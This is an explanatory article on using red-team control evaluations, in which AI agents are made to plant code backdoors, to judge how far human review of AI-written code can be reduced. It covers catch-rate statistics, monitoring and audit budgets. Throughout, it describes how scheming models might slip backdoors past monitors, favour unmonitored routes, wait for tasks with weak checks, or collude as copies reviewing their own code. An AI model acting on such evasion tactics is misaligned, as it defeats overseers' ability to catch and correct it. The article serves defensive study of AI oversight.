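# Red-team control evaluations as evidence for reducing human review of AI-written code

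## Code review, planted backdoors and the catch rate

A control evaluation tests whether the checks on an AI system would still work if the system were trying to defeat them. For software, a red team (the people or models assigned to defeat the checks) makes an AI plant backdoors in otherwise ordinary code, and the testers count how many the checks detect. A backdoor is code written to make a program misbehave under conditions its author chose. The share of backdoors the checks detect is the catch rate, and the share they miss is the miss rate. AI systems now write most of the new code at some leading technology companies, more than the people there can read. A high catch rate is one proposed reason for letting those people read less of it.

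### How a change enters a codebase

Programmers at a company work on a shared body of source code, called the codebase. To fix a fault or add a feature, a programmer usually writes the change in a separate copy and then opens a pull request, which is a proposal to add the change to the codebase after other people have checked it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) describes how this check usually works. Either the programmer or software picks one or more reviewers. The reviewers read the changed lines and comment on anything that worries them, the programmer revises, and after one or several rounds the reviewers accept or reject the change. An accepted change can then be merged into the codebase, and everyone who builds the program after that gets the new lines.

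Code review in this form is a lighter successor to code inspection, an older procedure with structured meetings and defined roles. Newman and colleagues list goals that include finding defects, improving the code and spreading knowledge of it through a team, but not catching a colleague who is sabotaging the product. The practice developed among people who mostly trusted each other's intentions but expected mistakes.

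### Why review has become the bottleneck

Anthropic's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged in May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. In September 2026 it was above 90%, according to the company's filing for its stock market listing, cited in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and engineers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*.

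These percentages do not all measure the same thing. Thubron warns in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* that some companies count new code, while others count shipped code or any work that AI assisted. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that Anthropic's filing never defines a "contribution". An earlier analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, shows how much the definition can matter. According to *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, when AI wrote roughly half of the lines that Anthropic merged, its share was probably nearer 90% if one also counted all other useful code, including scripts run only once. The difference matters for review because a script that nobody merges can run on the company's machines without ever becoming a pull request.

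The volume of code has grown as well. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Anthropic also reports an eightfold increase in code per quarter compared with 2021 to 2025. The filing gives a much larger figure of more than 45 times the 2024 daily average for the three months to the end of September. The daily figures may not count quite the same thing (merged lines in one case, "code contributed" in the other), so output may not have risen more than fivefold in a single quarter. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, since lines of code measure quantity and not quality. But lines are a roughly accurate measure of reviewers' workload, because somebody has to read them. If engineers read everything their colleagues wrote in 2024, and still read at the same speed for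 the same hours, they would get through an eighth of the code at eight times the volume and about 2% at 45 times.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief of information security, writes in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle* that once most developers were running several coding agents at a time, the team could move only as fast as people could review. (A coding agent is an AI system that carries out a programming task on its own, up to opening the pull request.) The same thing is happening outside AI companies. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) reports that agents started more than 40% of pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average change merged by a person at Meta grew by 106% in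 a year, counted in lines, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases amount to about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell over the same year.

Reviewers have responded partly by reading less closely. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. After ten months the company had nearly met the target, each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals with no comment. Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered, 56% found it harder to keep up with reviews than before AI authoring and 22% found it easier,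 and 35% said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they had wanted to.

In the same survey, 71% of respondents agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent. That shift may suit ordinary engineering, but a backdoor is usually only a few lines of code, and these reviewers are leaving line-by-line checks to machines.

### Bugs and backdoors

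A bug is an accidental flaw that sits wherever its author made a mistake. The author of a backdoor chooses where the flaw goes, what it looks like to a reader and what triggers it. Some bugs stay hidden for years by chance, but a backdoor can be designed to stay hidden. In a payroll program, a bug that pays everybody twice shows up on the first payday, and someone repairs it, while a backdoor that redirects one employee's salary on a date eighteen months away has no visible effect until then.

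Companies mostly judge their code review by bugs, because they can count them. He et al. found that the rates of reverts (merged changes that someone later undoes) and later fixes stayed flat while the load per reviewer doubled. This is decent evidence that thinner human review did not let in many more accidental bugs, but it is almost no evidence about backdoors. People revert a change when they notice a problem, and a dormant backdoor causes no noticeable problem. Both rates would have been just as flat if the 196,212 pull requests in the study had contained twenty dormant backdoors.

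Even if a company knew its codebase contained no backdoors, this would not show that review catches them, because the code's authors may never have tried to plant one. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for what AI companies should track as AI takes over more of their research, accordingly separates the share of AI-generated work found to have defects from the number and severity of incidents in which an AI system tried to subvert real work.

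Researchers worry that an AI might plant a backdoor because it is scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. Clinton's list of threats begins with one more familiar to security staff, in which an outsider compromises an agent, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads, and the agent then introduces a malicious change. He lists ordinary vulnerabilities separately. Whether the agent is scheming or compromised, the checks have much the same task, which is to find code deliberately written to escape detection.

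### What a control evaluation measures

A company can test whether its checks work by planting backdoors itself instead of waiting for real ones. Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced the method in *AI Control* (December 2023). Chan and colleagues define a metric of this kind called "oversight red-teaming". Testers instruct an AI to subvert normal research and development, for example by inserting backdoors or sabotaging experiments. They then report the percentage of subversive actions that the organisation's oversight systems detect, overall and for each category of task.

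The catch rate is broken down by category because the overall percentage depends on the task distribution, which is the mix of coding tasks on which a company tests or uses its checks. For example, checks that catch 95% of the flaws planted in web pages and 55% of those planted in networking code would score 91% on a test where 90% of the tasks are web pages and the rest are networking code, but only 75% on an even mix.

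Such a test requires an isolated copy of the company's working environment, a model that testers have prompted or trained to attack, and logs that match each attempt with any detection. The adversarial behaviour that the red team gives the model is called the attack policy. Chan and colleagues rate the feasibility of these tests as low to moderate, and they see adapting them to each company's infrastructure as the main remaining work. Anthropic already does something similar. Clinton writes that his team tries to get malicious changes past new AI reviewers, though he gives no catch rate. Published catch rates may be higher than is typical, since Chan and colleagues expect that organisations with strong results might share them selectively.

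One of the two limits Chan and colleagues state is that the catch rate does not measure whether a model would attempt subversion unprompted, because the AI in the test attacks on instruction. The rate measures how likely the checks are to detect an attempt if one occurs, so even a high rate does not give the number of backdoors in a codebase. Measuring only detection is partly convenient for a company unsure of its model's motives, because a control evaluation assumes the motive is bad and does not have to test it. Chan and colleagues also note that motives are hard to test, because frontier models increasingly recognise when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

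The other limit is that the test may not be realistic. Testers have to work in a sandbox, an environment sealed off from real systems, so that the planted code does no harm, and this may change how the model behaves. Even the direction of the error is hard to guess. A planted line might be easier to spot in a small test codebase than among millions of other lines, or it might be harder to spot because the small codebase lacks established coding conventions that would make it look odd.

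Chan and colleagues also class the metric as a measure of oversight capacity, meaning what an organisation's checks are able to do, rather than the oversight it achieves in practice. A company can have good checks but send only part of its AI's work through them, so it has to measure coverage, the share of AI activity that passes through the checks, separately. Scripts that are run once and never merged are an obvious place for coverage to fall short.

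### Who does the first reading

When people cannot read everything, another AI, called the monitor, usually reads a pull request first. In trusted monitoring, the monitor is a model that its developers judge unlikely to scheme, usually a weaker one that they reason could not carry out a plot of its own. In untrusted monitoring, the monitor is a model that might itself be working against its overseers, often a copy of the one that wrote the code. The weaker model may fail to understand clever code, and the copy may understand it but let it through anyway.

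Having a model check its own work, a form of untrusted monitoring, is already common. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by a vendor of AI code review, in which 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code that those agents wrote. Clinton argues that several reviewing agents, each with a narrow job, do not share biases and blind spots, and that if one makes a mistake or is compromised by an attacker, the others can catch it. This is a reasonable defence against accidents and against an outsider who controls a single agent, but it is weaker against scheming. If the reviewers are copies of one model, they may well share its aims, whatever their jobs.

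### One planted change, from pull request to verdict

Suppose the payroll program belongs to a company whose agents open 200 pull requests a day, and its engineers have time to read ten of them closely. Their audit budget, the number or share of changes that people can examine in detail, is ten pull requests a day.

A red team gives an agent an attack policy of doing its assigned task properly while also planting code that redirects one employee's salary. The task is to correct how the program rounds overtime. The agent does this, adds the planted code and opens a pull request that mentions only the rounding. The automated tests pass because none of them involves that employee. A trusted monitor reads all 200 of the day's pull requests and gives each a suspicion score from 0 to 100. The planted change scores 71, the sixth highest, so it is among the ten sent to an engineer. She sees that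 a rounding fix should not change bank details and rejects it, and the testers record a catch. If the monitor had scored the change at 40, it might have ranked thirtieth and merged without human review, and the testers would have recorded a miss. They would also have recorded a miss if the engineer had read the change and noticed nothing.

The other nine pull requests on her desk were honest, so the false alarm rate (the share of honest changes that the checks flag as suspicious) is 9 out of 199, or about 4.5%. The red team repeats the exercise on 50 days, planting a different change each time, and the checks stop 43 of the 50. The catch rate is 86% and the miss rate is 14%, but the margin of error is fairly wide with only 50 attempts.

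The share of attempts stopped also depends on how many changes the monitor covers. If only 90% of the agents' changes go through pull requests and the rest reach the company's machines by unmonitored routes, the checks would stop 0.90 × 0.86, or about 77%, of attempts spread evenly across all changes. An agent trying to succeed could favor the unmonitored routes, so 77% is optimistic.

Write N for the number of changes, p for the share of them that carry a backdoor, c for coverage and k for the catch rate. On the same assumption of even spread, the expected number of backdoors that get through is

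N × p × (1 − c × k).

The control evaluation measures only k, not p, the share of changes that carry a backdoor. If p were one in a thousand, an average of between one and two backdoors would get through in a month of 6,000 changes, and if p were zero, none would. The company ran the test because it does not know p.

### The question for the company

Given the 86% catch rate, the company might want to cut the ten close readings to five, or stop having people skim the remaining 190 pull requests. Whether it should depends first on what those readers were catching. If engineers skimming every pull request would have stopped 60% of the same planted changes, the company loses no protection against sabotage by relying on the monitor and ten close readings, although it may lose other benefits of review, such as people knowing their own codebase. If the engineers would have stopped 95%, the switch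 nearly triples the number of missed changes. The survey by Newman and colleagues suggests that the comparison should use reviewers as they now work, hurried and often less thorough than they would like.

Some companies have already reduced human review of AI-written code without settling when a catch rate justifies it. Anthropic, for example, reserves human review for regulated or truly critical code. In the hypothetical example, the 86% catch rate came from one red team attacking one program, and the company would be relying on it for code and authors that the test never included.

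## What a measured catch rate proves

The payroll company's checks stopped 43 of the 50 backdoors that its red team planted. Fifty attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the checks would miss future ones. A second run with the same red team and checks could easily end with 40 catches, or 46. Reports of AI tests often leave out this uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics.

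### When the checks miss nothing

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts and the checks catch every one. The measured miss rate is zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the checks really missed 2% of attempts, the probability of catching all 300 would be 0.98³⁰⁰, or about 0.2%. The company can reasonably rule out a 2% miss rate on that evidence, but not a 0.5% rate, at which the checks would catch all 300 attempts 22% of the time.

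Statisticians conventionally draw the line at 5%. The 95% upper bound is the miss rate m at which a clean run of n attempts would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05.

If none of 300 attempts is missed, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.99%. The rule of three approximates this bound as 3/n for n attempts. It works because the bound m satisfies (1 − m)^n = 0.05, the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − m is close to −m when m is small. Thirty attempts without a miss support a miss rate below about 10%, 300 support one below about 1%, and 3,000 support one below about 0.1%. Drug regulators rely on the same rule when no patient in a trial has suffered a particular side effect, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

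The more familiar error bar, which comes from a normal approximation, fails when the measured miss rate is zero. Its width is proportional to the square root of m(1 − m)/n, with the measured miss rate used for m, so the width is also zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Position* that this makes a perfect score on a handful of questions look certain.

The rule of three also holds only if the company fixes the number of attempts beforehand and counts every run. If the true miss rate is 1%, the checks will still catch all 300 backdoors in about 5% of runs. A company that repeated the run ten times would have about a 40% chance of at least one such result, and reporting only that one would be misleading. Adjusting the checks until they catch a particular set of 300 backdoors is no better, because the checks have then been fitted to that set.

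### When the checks miss some

With some misses, the same reasoning gives the exact binomial bound, also called the Clopper–Pearson bound. If the checks miss x attempts out of n, the 95% upper bound is the value of m at which x or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(n, i) × mⁱ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05, summing from i = 0 to i = x.

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i attempts out of n. With x = 0 only the first term remains, and the equation reduces to the one for a clean run. Standard statistical software solves it directly. For 300 independent attempts the results are:

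| Misses in 300 attempts | Measured miss rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |
| 30 | 10.0% | 13.3% |

The payroll company measured a miss rate of 14%, but with 7 misses in only 50 attempts, the upper bound on the true miss rate is about 25%. Its test therefore supports a catch rate of at least 75%, rather than the measured 86%.

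These bounds are one-sided because a true miss rate below the estimate is not a safety concern. Bowyer and colleagues find that the exact method gives wider intervals than necessary. They prefer either the Wilson interval, which is a better approximation than the familiar one, or a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely. In their simulations with 100 questions, the familiar "95%" intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For a safety decision, a bound that is too wide seems better than one that is too narrow. With 300 attempts and no misses, the choice hardly matters, because the exact and Bayesian bounds are both 0.99%.

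All of these methods treat each recorded catch as correct. If another AI model decides whether the monitor's warning really identified the planted code, that model's mistakes affect the catch rate. Arawjo found that running statistics on an AI judge's raw scores produces too many false findings, even when the judge agrees closely with human raters. To fix this, people can label a sample of the cases and use those labels to correct the rest.

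### Attempts that share a task

The examples so far have used independent attempts, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't help predict the outcome of another. Red teams' attempts are rarely independent, because setting up a realistic coding task takes effort, and planting several backdoors in each task is less work than building a new task for every backdoor. Suppose the 300 attempts consist of ten attempts on each of 30 tasks. If the monitor is poor at analyzing the code for one of those tasks, it may miss most of the ten backdoors there. The tenth attempt on a task then adds much less information than the first attempt on a new task.

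Survey statisticians measure this with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two attempts on the same task are no more alike in outcome than two attempts on different tasks, and 1 if all attempts on a task succeed or fail together. With b attempts per task, the variance of the result grows by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (b − 1) × ρ.

With ten attempts per task and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. Dividing the 300 attempts by 5.5 gives an effective sample size of about 55. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on the miss rate of 3/55, or about 5.5%, rather than the 1% that the clean run seemed to support.

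The value of ρ depends heavily on what the attempts have in common. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, estimated it at 0.74 for math problems generated from the same template, but only about 0.03 for programming tasks taken from the same code repository. Several backdoors planted in a single task are probably more like variants of a template than separate tasks in a repository, though this needs to be measured. With ten attempts per task, a correlation of 0.74 would reduce 300 attempts to about 39 and raise the bound to 7.7%. A correlation of 0.03 would leave about 236 attempts and a bound of 1.3%.

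Ignoring the problem can make confidence intervals too narrow. When Qiu drew 100 math problems from 10 templates instead of 100, the standard deviation of the score rose from 2.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as narrow as before, and only about half of them contained the true score. The textbook formula understated the growth in spread by 13 to 21% because it doesn't account for the limited pool of problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found a similar effect in a reading test with many questions per passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one, equivalent to having about a ninth as many independent questions.

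A run in which the checks miss nothing also can't show whether misses tend to cluster. *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions* (Parker, Talih and Malec, 2017) sets out the US health statistics agency's rule for the same problem in surveys. When nobody in a survey has the condition in question, the effective sample size is undefined, so the agency uses the full sample size but flags the estimate for an official to review. For AI tests, Qiu suggests estimating the correlation from earlier results. A company could use earlier rounds of red-teaming in which its checks missed more.

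Planting one backdoor in each of 300 tasks is better still. Repeating a task reduces the random variation between attempts, but not the variation that comes from which tasks the testers chose. In a worked example by Miller, where question difficulty is uniformly distributed, even unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance.

### From one attempt to many

A miss rate applies to a single attempt, but an AI that writes most of a company's code has thousands of opportunities to insert a backdoor. If the checks miss 10% of attempts and the AI makes 20, the probability that they catch all 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The probability that at least one backdoor gets through is therefore about 88%.

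Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a more general version of this formula to ask whether an AI model will misbehave at least once during deployment. If attempt i succeeds with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

Unequal probabilities raise the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, even if the average stays the same. If 18 of the 20 attempts had a 1% chance of success and the other two had 91%, the average would still be 10%, but the chance of at least one success would be 99%. Jones and colleagues find that much of the risk in deployment comes from a few inputs with unusually high probabilities, which a small test can easily leave out. They estimate how likely each test input is to cause a failure, even if it has not caused one yet, and extrapolate from the highest values. When they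 used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is useful for planning, but with an error of that size, a forecast miss rate of 0.1% could turn out to be 1%.

Even catching all of 300 independent attempts gives limited assurance that the next 300 will all be caught. If the true miss rate were at the upper bound of 1%, the probability that at least one of the next 300 gets through would be 95%. Averaging over all possible miss rates, as the Bayesian method does, lowers that probability to about 50%.

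If the company shuts the AI down for good the first time the checks catch it, a 10% miss rate means a 10% chance that at least one backdoor gets through, however many the AI had planned. The first attempt succeeds with probability 10%, and if it fails, there is no second attempt.

That 10% depends on strong assumptions about how the company responds. Somebody has to recognize the flagged code as an attack, although it may look like carelessness and arrive among many false alarms. The company must then withdraw every copy of the model before another copy's change goes through, and must not replace it with a successor that has the same aims. If 20 copies each make one attempt before anybody acts on the first alert, the probability that at least one gets through is 88% again.

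The cases in between are easy to calculate. Write m for the miss rate and s for the probability that a catch leads to a permanent shutdown. If the AI keeps trying until it either succeeds or loses access, it succeeds with probability

m / (m + (1 − m) × s).

With m at 10%, this is 10% if every catch leads to a shutdown, 18% if half do and 53% if one in ten does. If engineers usually just reject a suspicious change and ask the agent to try again, the figure is much closer to 53% than to 10%.

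Shutting the model down also doesn't remove a backdoor that was merged earlier, so the company would need to review the model's previous code. And an AI that expects to be shut down the first time it is caught has a reason to wait for a task where the checks are weak. Its chance of success is then the miss rate for that task, which may be far above the average miss rate.

As in the payroll example, the share of attempts stopped is the coverage multiplied by the catch rate. If both are 90%, the checks stop 81% of evenly spread attempts. The probability that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is then 98.5%, up from 88% with full coverage. Even if the company shuts the AI down at the first catch, the first attempt has a 19% chance of succeeding. Incomplete coverage also limits how much a company can gain from more testing. With 95% coverage, 300 independent test attempts, all caught, support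 an overall miss rate below about 6%, and 3,000 would lower that bound only to about 5.1%.

### What people catch after the checks have missed

A company choosing between automated checks and human reviewers can reasonably compare their catch rates. If people already review code after the automated checks have run, a backdoor gets through only when both miss it, so the company needs to know how often reviewers catch backdoors that the checks missed.

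Suppose a red team makes 100 attempts to insert a backdoor. The automated checks catch 90, and human reviewers catch 5 of the other 10. Removing the human reviewers would save a lot of engineers' time and lower the catch rate only from 95% to 90%, but it would double the number of backdoors that reach the codebase, from 5 to 10.

More generally, if human reviewers catch a share h of what the automated checks miss, removing human review multiplies the number of misses by 1/(1 − h). That is 1.25 if h is 20%, 2 if it is 50% and 10 if it is 90%. The checks' own catch rate does not appear in this formula, so better checks reduce the total number of misses but do not by themselves make human review redundant.

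A company also cannot infer h from how well people do on their own. Engineers who would catch 50 of the 100 backdoors unaided might catch all 10 that the checks miss, or none of them. People add little if they and the monitor tend to miss the same backdoors, but they may add a great deal, even with a mediocre catch rate, if they notice different kinds of problem.

Some evidence, though not from tests with backdoors, suggests that people and AI reviewers notice different things. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, studied changes to instruction files, the plain-language documents that tell coding agents how to behave in a particular codebase. They collected 1,962 valid concerns that reviewers had raised about such files, then gave three AI review tools the same changes and full access to the code. The tools raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. People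 tended to ask whether an instruction was true, complete or necessary, while AI reviewers commented more on structure. This is probably an extreme case. No compiler or test suite can check a sentence of English, most of the concerns were about ordinary mistakes, and the recall figures don't count problems that the tools found but people overlooked. But the study does show that an AI reviewer can comment on a change and still miss most of the concerns people would raise.

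Measuring h for backdoors takes a large test, because only the attempts that the checks miss count toward the estimate. Suppose the checks catch 270 of 300 independent attempts and people catch 15 of the remaining 30. The estimate of h is 50%, but the 95% interval runs from 31% to 69%, so removing people might multiply the misses by anything from about 1.5 to more than 3. If the checks catch all 300, people have no misses to review and the test can't measure h. It still shows that the checks miss at most about one in every 100 attempts of that kind, so people could be preventing at most that many successes.

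### Fixing the acceptable loss in advance

Medical researchers face a similar decision when a new treatment is cheaper or easier than the old one. They need to show only that it does not work much worse, so they use a non-inferiority trial. Before the trial, they choose a margin, the largest loss of benefit they would accept. Afterwards, they calculate a confidence interval for the loss and accept the new treatment only if the interval excludes any loss larger than the margin. *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* (Cuzick and Sasieni, 2022) treats the choice of margin as a key feature of the design.

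A software company could run the same kind of test on human review. Suppose it decides in advance to accept a loss of up to 3 percentage points in the catch rate. For each planted backdoor, the testers record whether the automated checks caught it and, if not, whether people did. The loss from removing people is the share of attempts that only people caught. If that is 3 out of 300 independent attempts, the measured loss is 1 point and the upper bound is 2.6 points, which is within the 3-point limit, so the change passes. If it is 15 out of 300, the measured loss is 5 points and the upper bound is 7.6, so the change fails. The first result would also fail if the attempts were clustered, with ten per task and a correlation of 0.5 between attempts on the same task, because the upper bound would rise to about 7 points.

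Finding "no significant difference" between the two arrangements is not enough. Suppose the checks and human review together stop 47 of 50 attempts, and the checks alone stop 43 of a different 50. With samples this small, an ordinary significance test would not detect a difference, but the true loss in catch rate could be as large as about 18 points. This mistake is common even in medicine. *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* reviewed 16 articles and found that seven had claimed non-inferiority because a test for a difference failed to find one.

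The units of the margin matter too. A fall in the catch rate from 95% to 90% and a fall from 99% to 94% are both losses of 5 percentage points, but the first doubles the number of backdoors that get through and the second increases it sixfold. A company that worries mainly about successful attacks should probably set its margin as a ratio of misses rather than in percentage points.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening did roughly that. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, randomly assigned 105,934 women either to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening in which an AI system decided whether a scan needed one reader or two. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was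 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set a margin of 20%, so the top of that interval had to be below 1.20. It was only just below, even though the AI group had the lower rate, because interval cancers are rare even among 100,000 women. The reading workload fell by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

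Software companies cannot copy this design completely. The researchers could count real failures because a missed cancer usually causes symptoms eventually, but a company has to rely on the backdoors it planted itself. An AI model might also behave differently when a company changes how it reviews code, while a tumor is unaffected by a hospital changing its readers.

To set the margin, US drug regulators recommend starting from the smallest benefit that the old treatment plausibly has over no treatment, then requiring the new one to keep a meaningful part of it, typically at least half, as *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy* explains. A company that has never measured what its reviewers catch cannot estimate the smallest plausible benefit of their review. Requiring only half the benefit may also be far too lenient if a single backdoor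 could do serious damage.

The company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because otherwise it can always pick one that the results satisfy. It should also publish the bound itself, so that readers who would have chosen a stricter margin can judge for themselves. *Superiority and non-inferiority* makes this argument with an HIV trial whose margin was 12 points, although the data ruled out any loss greater than 4.7 points.

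A process with less human review can pass the test and still catch fewer backdoors than the old one. *A clinician's guide to the assessment and interpretation of noninferiority trials* notes that a treatment can be definitely worse than the old one and still fall within the margin. This is rare in medicine, but it should be expected when a company removes a layer of review and changes nothing else, because the backdoors that only people caught will now be missed. The test shows whether that total loss is small enough to accept.

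### The claim that a result supports

A confidence bound accounts only for luck in the draw of attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes in its *New Report* (2026) between a system's accuracy on the questions in a test and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Uncertainty about the wider population is larger, because the testers might have drawn an unusual set. Only the wider population matters to a company deciding about future code, and the bound applies to it only if the test tasks are roughly a random sample of the company's work. If the red team picked 30 tasks because they were convenient to set up, no statistical formula can make the bound apply to next month's pull requests.

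The bound also cannot be extended to other red teams or models, because the test included only one of each. In Qiu, a standard method that estimates uncertainty by resampling repositories failed on sets of 40 programming tasks drawn from a single repository. The method had nothing to resample, and its 95% intervals never contained the true score. Results from a single red team likewise cannot be used to estimate how much red teams differ.

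If the checks catch all 300 attempts on 30 randomly chosen tasks, the company could claim with 95% confidence that they will miss at most about 5.5% of the backdoors written by this version of the coding model. This assumes that the model follows this red team's attack policy on tasks from the same pool, and that the correlation within tasks is no more than 0.5. The claim applies only to checks with the same monitor version, threshold for suspicion and audit budget. If the company upgrades the coding model or the monitor, it has to run the test again before it can make the same claim about the new version.

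## How a limited budget of human audits is spent

The size of the audit budget can affect the catch rate as much as the monitor does. Suppose a company's AI submits 10,000 code changes a week and its engineers can audit 200 of them, or 2%. If they pick the 200 at random, they have a 2% chance of auditing any given backdoor. If they recognize 70% of the backdoors they audit, the catch rate is 0.02 × 0.70, or 1.4%.

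If the engineers instead audit the 200 changes that the monitor scores as most suspicious, they will review every backdoor that ranks in the top 2%. If the monitor ranks 80% of backdoors that high, the catch rate is 0.80 × 0.70, or 56%. That is forty times the rate for the same number of random audits.

Random audits look better against an AI that tries repeatedly. If it plants 35 backdoors, the engineers have a slightly better than even chance of opening at least one. But they will probably miss most of the others, so this helps only if the first discovery leads the company to search the AI's earlier work.

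### Comparing catch rates at the same budget

Almost any monitor can reach a high catch rate if people read enough of what it flags. The payroll company's engineers reached their 86% catch rate by reading ten of each day's 200 changes, or 5%. With a 2% budget, they would have read four a day and missed the planted change that ranked sixth.

The table compares two hypothetical monitors on the stream of 10,000 changes. It shows how often each monitor ranks a backdoor high enough for a human to audit it, without accounting for backdoors the auditor misses.

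| Changes audited per week | False alarm rate | Monitor A | Monitor B | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.5% | 55% | 20% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 1% | 70% | 32% | 1% |
| 200 | 2% | 80% | 50% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 88% | 90% | 10% |
| 2,000 | 20% | 90% | 99% | 20% |

The false alarm rate is nearly equal to the share of changes audited, because almost all changes are honest. A report that monitor B catches 99% and monitor A catches 80% could be accurate and still lead this company to the wrong choice, because B needs 2,000 audits a week to catch 99% and catches only 50% with 200.

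Testers often plot these figures as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the catch rate on the vertical. Each point corresponds to one suspicion threshold. Lowering the threshold moves the point up and to the right, because the monitor flags more backdoors and more honest changes. Flagging changes at random gives a straight diagonal line. A company can find the false alarm rate its audit budget allows on the horizontal axis and read the catch rate from the curve at that point.

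A common summary is the area under the whole curve, which equals the probability that a randomly chosen backdoor scores higher than a randomly chosen honest change. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93 for A and 0.95 for B. B's area is larger because it catches more backdoors at false alarm rates that would require thousands of audits a week.

A backdoor's rank also depends on how the honest changes in the test score. If testers set the threshold using 300 honest changes and six of them score above it, the measured false alarm rate is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.7% to 4.3%. At a company with 10,000 real changes a week, the same threshold could flag anywhere from 70 to 430 of them. The company can avoid most of this error by scoring a few weeks of its ordinary changes, nearly all of which are presumably honest.

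### Why nearly every flag is false

Suppose exactly one of the 10,000 changes carries a backdoor, and the monitor is perfect in the sense that it always ranks the backdoor in the top 200. The engineers will still find 199 honest changes for every backdoor. In general, if p is the share of changes with a backdoor, k the share of backdoors that the monitor flags and f the false alarm rate, the share of flags that are correct is

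p × k / (p × k + (1 − p) × f).

When p is tiny, f affects what an auditor sees much more than k does. If the monitor flagged only half of all backdoors, the share of correct flags would fall from one in 200 to about one in 400. Cutting the false alarm rate from 2% to 0.2% would instead raise that share to about one in 21.

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, worked through the same problem for intrusion-detection software. He imagined a small computer installation that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two intrusions. If a detector caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on one harmless record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be correct. Lowering the detection rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%. With a false alarm rate of one in 1,000, though, only about 2% of alarms would be correct, even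 if the detector caught every intrusion.

Axelsson expected the security officer to start ignoring alarms well before that point. He had no experiments on security staff to draw on, but research on operators of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. A code auditor with a fixed quota of 200 changes can't ignore the alarms altogether, but may read each change less carefully after months of finding nothing.

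Because backdoors are rare, a high share of honest changes among those the monitor doesn't flag is also no evidence that the monitor works. With one backdoor in 10,000 changes, that share is at least 99.99% even if the monitor never catches anything.

### What people miss when targets are rare

In the psychology paper *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, and varied the share of images that contained one. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

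Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the experiment with 20 people, who each searched 1,400 images, and found much the same pattern. But among the half who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, prevalence had no statistically significant effect. People had often noticed the tool just after answering "no". Because participants took less than three seconds per image on average, Fleck and Mitroff argued that the effect of prevalence might not carry over to slower work such as radiology.

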